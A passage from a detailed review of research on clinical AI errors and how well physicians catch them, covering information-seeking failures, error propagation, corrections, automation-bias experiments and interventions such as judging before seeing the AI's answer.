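Wu and colleagues also gave each model the complete set of results at once. The models still failed in 45% of the cases they had failed before, so those were errors of interpretation, which a reviewer with the same results could in principle spot. In the other 55%, the model could have done better with evidence it never requested. A reviewer of its file would not have that evidence either.

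Four emergency physicians in China did the same task and missed 33.6% of the time-critical conditions, with individual rates from 25.6% to 50.0%. They read translated cases in an unfamiliar program, and each had a different set, so the results are weak evidence for ranking physicians against models. They do show that physicians working from a screen also miss dangerous conditions.

Models may also seek less information as a case goes on. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds. Models requested about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but 26% in the third, where they often did not read genetic results that should have determined the treatment. Models that requested more information were more accurate overall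 (a correlation of 0.69).

This was hard to see in the models' explanations. Braitsch and colleagues graded the written reasoning of 17 models, and 91% of it met a published standard for high-quality clinical reasoning. Across all 32 models, fewer than half of the diagnoses in the first and last rounds were fully correct. So reading an AI's explanation is a weak form of review unless the physician also checks which results the AI opened.

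Pushing an AI to leave out less may lead it to recommend more harmful actions. In *RealICU* (2026), a benchmark built on intensive-care records, one agent beat a simpler retrieval system by more than 20 points at recommending the right actions, but the rate of harmful recommendations doubled from 0.234 to 0.473. Agents tended to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the full set of treatments before ruling out reasons not to give them. If a hospital reduced its AI's omissions this way, its physicians would need to check the added recommendations more carefully.

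Checking a single weak step would not be enough for longer tasks either. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI agents in a copy of a hospital's record system on 100 tasks from real specialist consultations. The agents had to find data, interpret it, place orders and write notes. The best agent, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, but only 28% in all three attempts. Failures were spread over retrieval, reasoning and action. The tasks averaged 6.7 graded checkpoints. If success requires passing all of them and errors are independent, a 46% completion rate corresponds to about 89% success at each checkpoint.

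### Whether an early error spoils the rest of the case

If early errors usually spread, a physician should concentrate on the first steps. Choi and colleagues report evidence that they do. At each step of an *ASCENT* case, the model lists suspected conditions and receives a score between 0 and 1, which falls if it lists wrong conditions or omits right ones. In the standard test, the model is given the clinicians' correct impression from the previous step. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.66 at the first step, 0.74 at the second and 0.76 after that.

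The researchers then made o3-mini continue from its own earlier impressions. Its overall score fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and it did not recover after any of its 275 wrong answers. Choi and colleagues conclude that error propagation is "a fundamental obstacle for clinical deployment".

Their own data make this hard to accept. At the first step there is no earlier impression to inherit, so both versions of the test should give the same score, but it had already dropped from 0.66 to 0.14. Something other than inherited errors must have caused most of that drop, perhaps a difference in how the two tests were set up. In another experiment, the researchers planted a faulty earlier impression in 75 test problems, and o3-mini's score fell by at most 0.05. The model could evidently disregard a bad starting point, at least one it hadn't produced itself.

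Braitsch and colleagues found that when a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, it reached a fully correct one by the last round in 34.4% of cases. This varied between models. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered in seven of eight such cases, and Qwen3 Next 80B in one of 14. About half of the first diagnoses that were correct became wrong or incomplete by the end, mostly because the later rounds required a more precise answer, such as the genetic subtype of a leukaemia.

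Conversations with patients show a similar pattern. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, the five models gave a wrong answer 35–44% of the time after a previous wrong answer, but only 6–22% of the time after a correct one. This does not prove that the first error caused the second, because some conversations are harder than others, and a model will make several mistakes in those even if each answer is independent.

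Chen and colleagues' correction experiment avoids this problem by following the same cases from the same error. Without feedback, only 24.0% of first errors were gone by the next decision. Most errors therefore last long enough for a physician to find them at the next check, but they can affect the patient in the meantime.

### Rejecting a decision and correcting it

For this experiment, Chen and colleagues stopped each trajectory at its first error and restarted it from that point four times, with different feedback each time. In the first version, the AI received no feedback. In the second, it was told only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. In the third, it received a structured correction with the problem, the right action and the clinical reason. In the fourth, it received the same content in ordinary prose. Each version ran for two more decision points,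 and clinicians rated the results for 150 errors without knowing which feedback the AI had received.

| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next decision | New, unrelated unsafe problem within two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection only | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting the AI's answer without explanation was about as effective as giving no feedback, because the AI rarely identified what was wrong. Corrections written in ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of errors, almost the same share as structured corrections, so a physician who explains the problem in a sentence or two would not need a special form.

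Fixing the original error often did not make the case safe. After a structured correction, 39.6% of cases had the original error fixed, a defensible next decision and no new unsafe problem within two decisions. In 21.4%, the AI fixed the error but a new, potentially unsafe problem followed. In about another 13%, the AI fixed the error but its next decision was still not defensible.

Chen and colleagues suggest that corrections become outdated as new evidence arrives. Suppose a physician tells the AI to treat the woman's pain as an acute coronary syndrome and start anti-clotting drugs. The next day a blood count suggests internal bleeding, but the AI continues the drugs because it is still following the earlier instruction. Consistent with this explanation, claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21.0% of the new problems after a structured correction and 13.0% after a bare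 rejection.

This can explain only part of the difference. If every affected case had one new problem, such claims would account for about 4 of the 10.5 percentage points by which corrections exceeded rejections. Faulty corrections may have contributed. The counting method could also matter, because a problem counted as new only if it was unrelated to the original error. The original error usually persisted after a bare rejection, and raters may have attributed later problems to it.

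An AI model, not a physician, drafted the corrections, according to the appendix. It used the evidence available at the time of the error, the faulty decision, and the AI judge's description of what was wrong. The judge had the patient's final diagnosis and a checklist of typical errors for that disease. Clinicians later rated 72.0% of the corrections as valid and 9.0% as introducing a new risk.

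The 73.6% is therefore the success rate of a correction after someone else has found the error in hindsight. A physician on the ward has to find the error first. If that physician caught 60% of errors and corrected each one as effectively as in the experiment, about 54% of all errors would be gone by the next decision, including uncaught errors that disappear without feedback. If the physician only clicked "reject", about 24% would be gone, the same as with no review.

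A rejection helps more when the AI needs approval before it acts, because a drug the physician refuses never reaches the patient. This does not help when the AI omits an action. The physician then has to say what is missing, which is already a correction with clinical content.

A live reviewer who has spoken to the patient and knows how the ward works might write better corrections than the model did, but might also correct decisions that were sound. Clinicians confirmed only 84 of the 150 supposed errors. Among those 84, structured corrections resolved the error 54 percentage points more often than bare rejections, but new unsafe problems were still 11 points more common with structured corrections. Chen and colleagues do not report separately what happened when the AI received a correction it did not need, so their results do not show the effect of wrongly overriding it.

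In the experiment, the AI received each correction once, with no further input from a physician. In practice, a physician could check the next day whether the correction still fits the new results, and withdraw it if it doesn't. Chen and colleagues did not test whether this would reduce the 30.2%, but the decisions that follow a correction seem risky enough to review, even in a hospital that otherwise reviews only a sample.

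## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

To measure how often clinicians notice AI errors, researchers give them advice that is wrong in a known way and see what they decide. Most of these experiments look for commission errors, in which the clinician follows the wrong advice. The headline figures range from 7% to about 80%, largely because the researchers counted different things.

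### Wrong suggestions about images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Every suggestion was correct in a training round of ten images, but the researchers attached a wrong category to 12 of the 40 that followed.

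| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never read without suggestions, so the experiment cannot separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice. For example, if the inexperienced group would have scored 60% alone, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. A wrong BI-RADS category is also not the same as a missed cancer. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study, notes that the category is not a diagnosis.

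The radiologists also rejected correct suggestions, with each group choosing another category about a fifth of the time. These count as false overrides, although some were probably ordinary disagreements over borderline images. Copying all 40 suggestions would have scored 70%. Weighting the table's figures to match that mix of 70% correct and 30% wrong suggestions gives the three groups overall scores of about 62%, 64% and 71%, so only the very experienced radiologists did as well as the fictitious tool.

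An experiment using cases of acute respiratory failure did include an unaided baseline. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. For each patient, the clinicians reviewed the symptoms, examination and laboratory results, and chest X-ray, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed two cases without AI and six with its predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

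Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3.

Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. For the biased models, the map could highlight something irrelevant, such as an elderly patient's low bone density. A clinician who understood the map therefore had a reason to reject the prediction, but accuracy with the biased model and the map was still 9.1 points below the baseline. The map recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so it may have had no effect, and even at the top of the interval about four points of the loss would remain. With the standard model and the map, accuracy was 4.4 points above the baseline. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.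 That is hard with a heat map, because it shows which areas the model relied on but not what the model inferred from them.

The fall was much smaller than in mammography. Clinicians scored 14.2 points lower with the biased model than with the standard one, compared with a drop of 37 to 60 points for radiologists given wrong suggestions instead of right ones. One likely reason is that the clinicians had a history and laboratory results to check the prediction against. Another is that Jabbour and colleagues scored three diagnoses per patient, and a model that is wrong about pneumonia can still be right about heart failure.

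### Seven per cent of what?

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those an AI makes by itself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a working AI model that made its own mistakes. The model was very accurate on about half of the study's images and substantially wrong on the others.

The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this number to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that a mutation is absent. The participants made their estimates first without AI, then again two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side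 of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, as the true percentage.

In 67 of the 560 aided readings, an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. The change corrected a wrong judgement in 29 readings and made a right one wrong in 38, which gives the study's 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560). On average, though, the AI brought the estimates closer to the truth. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. A tool can therefore improve the average estimate without making the yes-or-no decision based on it any safer.

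The 7% is the share of all 560 readings in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement. The share among readings where an expert who was initially correct received wrong advice is higher, because the 560 also include readings in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, and no such reversal was possible in those. If, for example, 150 readings had combined a correct first judgement with wrong AI advice, the 38 reversals would be about a quarter of them.

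Some of the reversals may also have been unrelated to the AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot between pathologists, and a pathologist who says 23% one week could easily say 27% two weeks later. A group that read the images twice without AI would have shown how many reversals to expect from this variation alone.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI. If I is the first estimate, A the AI's estimate and F the final one, then:

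reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. A reliance of zero means ignoring the AI, and one means adopting its estimate. The average reliance was 0.51. Experts relied less on the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, but they still relied on it somewhat, so they could only partly tell good advice from bad.

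Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. There were 19 harmful reversals in each condition, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few reversals, this difference is only suggestive.

### How much experience protects

The mammography experiment included only five very experienced radiologists. When the AI suggestion was wrong, they answered correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced radiologists, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Experience made a clear difference when the supposed AI rated an image as more suspicious than it was. On the researchers' measure of how strongly these suggestions influenced readers, the inexperienced group scored 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced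 1.2.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reported a similar result for brain scans. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI markings. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a bulge that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

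These were all false alarms, which give the expert a specific spot to check and dismiss. Experience may help less when the AI misses something, because nothing prompts the reader to look.

Among the pathology experts, reliance on AI was 0.06 lower with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. The most experienced band would therefore be about 0.18 below the least experienced, though only two participants had worked for under five years. Lower reliance isn't always good, because an experienced doctor may also dismiss correct advice. The experts felt more confident with AI than without it, and the more confident they felt while using it, the more they relied on it, so a hospital shouldn't treat a reviewer's confidence as proof of a careful check.

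Students may not always benefit from AI advice, even when it comes from a real system and is often useful. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of arms and hands. Their AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations from a real hospital. Each participant judged three of these, first alone, then with a heat map and the AI's verdict. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or, among students, when the X-ray showed an abnormality. Both groups trusted the AI less by the end.

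### Flawed advice from a chatbot

On written cases, physicians have to judge whether an argument is sound, with no marked spot to inspect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of this with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional references, or both.

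Half the physicians received the chatbot's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Participants earned a point for each plausible diagnosis and for each correct finding for or against it, and up to three points for proposing suitable next steps. The most likely diagnosis was worth up to 18 points, so the score depends heavily on that answer. In an earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), it was worth at most two points.

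Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. These averages differ by 11.6 percentage points, but the reported gap is 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The reported gap is larger because the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the difference between physicians who were alike in the other characteristics it included.

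Such an adjustment can matter in a small trial. With 22 physicians per group, one group may by chance have better diagnosticians, and under a time limit the two groups may complete slightly different mixes of cases. Here the adjustment widened the gap, which suggests that the group with flawed advice had slight advantages in other respects and that the raw averages understated the effect. The gap also widened for the most likely diagnosis alone. Accuracy was 90.5% with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, a gap of 14.4 points before adjustment and 18.3 after.

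The registered plan compares the groups over all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups, so neither gap measures the effect of a single piece of wrong advice. If the groups did equally well on those three cases, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points in the score and 37 in the most likely diagnosis. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. If the flawed advice affected only those who read it, it lowered their scores on the flawed cases by an average of roughly 40 points.

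The control group also had ChatGPT. The trial therefore shows that flawed advice leads to worse diagnoses than sound advice, but not whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a university talk, incorrectly describes the 14 points as a drop relative to "unassisted physicians".

### Would a wrong colleague mislead doctors as much?

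Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source misleads people. A physician may abandon a correct diagnosis just as readily after reading a wrong one in a referral letter or hearing one from a senior colleague. If so, the trial measured the effect of wrong information in general, and calling it automation bias implies that advice from a machine has a special effect, which nobody has demonstrated.

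To settle this, a trial would need a group that receives the same flawed text under a human colleague's name, a group that receives sound advice under that name, and a group that receives no advice, to show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Suppose flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points relative to sound advice when attributed to ChatGPT and by 9 when attributed to the colleague. The AI label would then account for 5 of the 14 points. The wording would have to be identical under both names, because a chatbot's fluent prose may persuade people whoever they think wrote it.

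The objection applies to the other experiments too. Jabbour and colleagues had a baseline without AI, but their comparison does not show whether a biased human adviser would have done less damage. When a trial lacks the comparison its conclusion needs, Sánchez treats its findings as signals that call for further study, not as demonstrated effects.

The objection matters more for choosing a remedy than for measuring how often a hospital's reviewers catch errors, because an uncaught error reaches the patient whether the doctor trusted a machine or would have trusted anybody. If any confident suggestion misleads doctors, courses about the weaknesses of AI address only part of the problem, and asking a colleague for a second opinion carries some of the same risk.

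### Evidence that contradicts the AI

Physicians in practice also see what happens to their patients, which should expose a bad tool over time. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians recruited online. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI label described 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The label was meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

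| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Share given the drug, "high" / "low" sensitivity | 89.3% / 55.7% | 78.3% / 36.8% |
| Average rating, "high" / "low" sensitivity | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the label looked true because physicians acted on it. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients and 48% of the "low" ones would recover, only because more of the "high" patients got an effective drug. The average physician also left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients fare without the drug. Because of the label, many "low" patients did not get a drug that would have helped them.

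This excuse does not apply to the second experiment, in which 70% of patients recovered whatever the physician did. The average physician left about 19 "low" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, but still gave the useless drug a rating of 47 for that group. The AI did not cause all of this, because people often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway, an error psychologists call an illusion of causality. Only the gap of about 20 points between the two groups can be attributed to the label.

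An earlier study by the same group had found this pattern in members of the public, so medical training did not obviously protect physicians from it. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as less reliable or viewed AI less favourably did not follow the label significantly less.

The physicians had little chance to use what they know, because they had no patient history or test results. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and many may reasonably have assumed it had, since doctors normally work with classifications that others have tested. Vinas and colleagues also had no comparison group that saw labels from a human expert, so the physicians may again have been trusting an authority more than a machine.

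### Drafts sent without a change

In all of these experiments, clinicians had to enter their own judgement. A physician reviewing an AI's draft can just press "send", which makes under-checking easier. Biro and colleagues (2025) studied this with the messages that patients send through a hospital's website. PC Med Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians from one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area answered 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. Four drafts contained errors.

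The physicians sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to epocrates, a clinical reference service. Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 failed to correct a given error adequately, so the catch rate was 25–35%. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

For each erroneous draft, seven to nine physicians sent it unedited, so another four to eight must have edited it without correcting the error. A hospital that treated every edited draft as properly reviewed would miss this second group. It also couldn't tell from an edit log whether physicians who sent a draft unedited had checked it too little or trusted it too much. No group in the experiment wrote replies without AI, so it is unclear whether patients would have received fewer errors that way.

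### Why there is no single rate of automation bias

These experiments used different comparisons and different amounts of wrong advice, and in only one of them could clinicians avoid seeing the advice altogether.

| Experiment | Compared with | Wrong advice | Could clinicians avoid seeing it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | The same readers with right suggestions | 12 of 40 images | No | 20–46% correct, against 80–82% |
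| Jabbour and colleagues | The same clinicians without AI | Biased model in 3 of 6 aided cases | No | 11.3 points lower |
| Rosbach and colleagues | The same experts two weeks earlier | Large errors on about half the images | No | 7% of aided readings went from right to wrong |
| Qazi and colleagues | Other physicians with sound advice | 3 of 6 cases | Yes | 14.0 points lower, adjusted |
| Vinas and colleagues | The drug's true effect | A meaningless label on every patient | No | Ratings about 20 points apart |
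| Biro and colleagues | No comparison group | 4 of 18 drafts | No, but they could rewrite it | 65–75% missed a given error |

Experiments with the same design can report different rates of automation bias if they define it differently. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Rosbach and colleagues counted such an answer only if the clinician had been right before seeing the AI's advice. Suppose clinicians see wrong advice in 100 readings. In 20 they would have made the same mistake anyway, and in 15 they give up a correct answer. The first definition gives a rate of 35% and the second 15%. Rosbach and colleagues also included readings with correct advice in the total. If there were 300 of those in this example, the second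 rate would drop below 4%.

A rate calculated over all readings rises and falls with how often the AI is wrong, so similar rates can come from very different behaviour. This weakens one of Rosbach and colleagues' arguments. They note that the 7% rate falls within the 6–11% that Goddard and colleagues found in other specialties, and take this as a sign that automation bias is robust across clinical settings. They also cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. That is a relative increase, so clinicians who err 20% of the time unaided would err about 25% of the time with faulty support.

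The figures closest to a catch rate are the 25–35% from the patient messages and the 20–46% from mammography, although a radiologist can notice that a suggestion is wrong and still choose another wrong category. Both are well below the 60% assumed in the six-step example. With a catch rate of 30%, physician review of every step in that example would leave a harmful error in 15.7% of cases, compared with 21.7% without review.

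### What planted errors leave out

The AI advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate from a tool in daily use. In the four experiments with a set number of planted errors or biased predictions, these made up 22% to 50% of the advice. People tend to miss rare errors, whereas frequent ones can make them more alert, as the falling trust in the study by Rainey and colleagues suggests. For this reason, clinicians could catch an even smaller share of AI errors in practice.

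Other differences could make error rates higher in experiments than in practice. A physician in a clinic can go back to the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, and is responsible for the outcome. Participants in an online study have nothing at stake and may take less care than they would at work. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure on pathologists usually comes from a backlog of specimens rather than a countdown on each image.

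Researchers also choose which errors to plant. Qazi and colleagues chose errors that a trained doctor should recognise, but an AI's own errors may cluster in difficult cases, where the doctor is likely to be wrong too. The two experiments with working models included such errors, but both used image models on narrow tasks, and the mistakes a current language model makes in a long case may be quite different.

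A simulated tool with fixed suggestions also can't show how trust develops over months of use, or whether doctors learn which kinds of advice to doubt. None of these experiments measures how often an AI gives wrong advice in practice or what happens to the patient afterwards, which only studies in working clinics can show.

A hospital could learn more about its own reviewers by adding test cases to their normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. The test cases would have to be about as rare as the AI's real errors, so collecting enough of them would take a long time. They would also have to use invented patients, or someone would have to stop each planted error before it reached a real patient.

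## Experiments on getting clinicians to check better

Training and explanations have done little so far to help clinicians catch AI errors. The physicians in the Pakistani ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased models made clinicians less accurate, and heat maps explaining the models' output recovered little of that loss. Researchers have since tried changing whether the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first, adding warnings to the AI's advice, and reminding doctors that they are responsible for the decision.

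### Judging first while the AI gets worse

Cognitive forcing makes clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Without it, the AI's answer can act as an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little. A doctor who has already read an ECG as abnormal should, in theory, be less likely to change that reading if the AI calls it normal.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants each classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Half saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, classified the recording and rated their confidence, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In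 the experiment, its accuracy was 90% in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy there equals the share of wrong verdicts that participants rejected. That share was 65% among participants who saw the AI's verdict first and 52%, close to chance, among those who made their own judgment first.

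The gap between the groups could be chance, since the reported spread of scores implies a 95% interval of about −2 to 27 percentage points, but there is no sign that judging first helped. The unaided first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so participants in this group must often have classified the sound correctly and then switched to a wrong answer. Their confidence in those first answers still fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made participants doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

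Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the AI's decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

The sample was inexperienced, with final-year medical students making up 37.5% of it and only 11 experienced physicians. The last block differed from the others in a second way, because the researchers deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong. Participants' first answers in that block were not significantly worse despite the mismatch, so confusion about the recordings probably does not explain the errors they made after seeing the AI's verdict. But the confusion may have made them less sure of themselves, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of the verdict.

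### Starting with the AI when the AI is good

The order of opinions had a different effect in a trial with a more accurate AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomised 70 American physicians to use a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own opinion. The physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. In both groups, the AI could list where its assessment agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticise each diagnosis.

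Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. Before seeing the AI's opinion, the second group scored 75% using ordinary references. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). They also took slightly less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 688, but this difference was not significant either.

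One reason may be that the AI was better than the physicians. It scored 87% alone, so a physician who anchored on its answer usually gained. Its advice contained no planted errors, so the trial does not measure a catch rate. The trial does show that even good advice can do harm, because among physicians who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw the AI's opinion, though it rose in 36%.

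The AI also anchored on the physicians' answers. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the chatbot with the case, and instructing it to ignore them did not always work. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first and in 3% when the AI did. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, so software that asks the physician to judge first should have the AI finish its assessment before it receives the physician's.

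Diagnosing cases before seeing the AI's answer also failed to keep clinicians' opinions independent in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026). The AI, PULSE, listed the right diagnosis first in 57.3% of 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases. In serial use, five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then revised their answers after reading PULSE's. In concurrent use, three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start.

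Huang and colleagues calculated a correction rate, the share of initially wrong diagnoses that a physician corrected after seeing the AI's advice, and a misleading rate, the share of initially correct diagnoses that a physician replaced with a wrong one. The five specialists' correction rates ranged from 35.4% to 47.2%. The other results imply a sizeable misleading rate, although the researchers describe harmful switches as rare. Working alone, the junior specialists were right in 34.6% of cases on average. Correcting about 41% of the rest would have raised that to 61% if they had kept all their correct diagnoses, but they finished between 47.6% and 56.1%, so they must have lost roughly a quarter of their correct diagnoses. Every specialist still gained overall, because they had far more wrong diagnoses to correct than right ones to lose.

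PULSE's first choice was wrong in 35 cases. The specialists who had judged first ended up with the right diagnosis in no more than three of these, compared with three to 14 for physicians who had PULSE from the start. Cognitive forcing should have the opposite effect. The groups were tiny and differed in experience, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of judging first. But the pattern is plausible, because the AI's opinion is the only new information at the second look, and the obvious response is to move towards it.

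### Explanations that arrive too early

The best evidence for having clinicians make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University. In it, 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 images of skin disease with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only the AI's prediction, while others also got a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. Half gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. The rest saw the output first, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden.

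The order made no difference to final accuracy. But when the language model's explanation came first, the share of "deferential" physicians, meaning those who were right only on images the AI also got right, was 19 percentage points higher than when the physician went first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published version, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

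The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each of the eight combinations of order and explanation had about 19 physicians, so 19 percentage points is about four people. The "deferential" label is also unreliable on such a hard task, because physicians named the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of images without AI. At that rate, someone who ignored the AI completely would have about a 74% chance of missing all of the two or three images that the AI got wrong, and could be labelled deferential as a result. This problem affects both orders, so it does not explain the gap, but it makes the gap hard to interpret.

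The same problem weakens the study's more encouraging result, that wrong predictions barely lowered physicians' accuracy, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have few correct answers for a wrong prediction to change. They also left much good advice unused, since even with AI they named the right diagnosis first in only about a third of images. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports a suggestion to ask the physician for a hypothesis first and then use the AI to point out other conditions worth considering, which would address both problems.

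What the AI's explanation contains may matter as much as when it appears. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 published cases each. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in about 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, and in 63–80% with the list.

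Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helps doctors find the flaw in it. However, radiologists who got the diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong advice just as rarely, in 25–31% of cases. The list of five possible diagnoses seems to have made radiologists follow wrong advice more often, perhaps because it looked complete and they didn't think of a sixth. GPT-4 also made different mistakes depending on the format, on four cases with step-by-step reasoning and seven with the list, so some of the difference may come from the cases.

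### Why a first opinion helps in some tasks and fails in others

Requiring doctors to judge a case before they see the AI's answer keeps them from skipping the check, but they can still abandon a correct reading when the AI disagrees. In the heart-sound experiment, everyone who judged first had examined the evidence, so they gave up correct answers because they trusted the AI too much.

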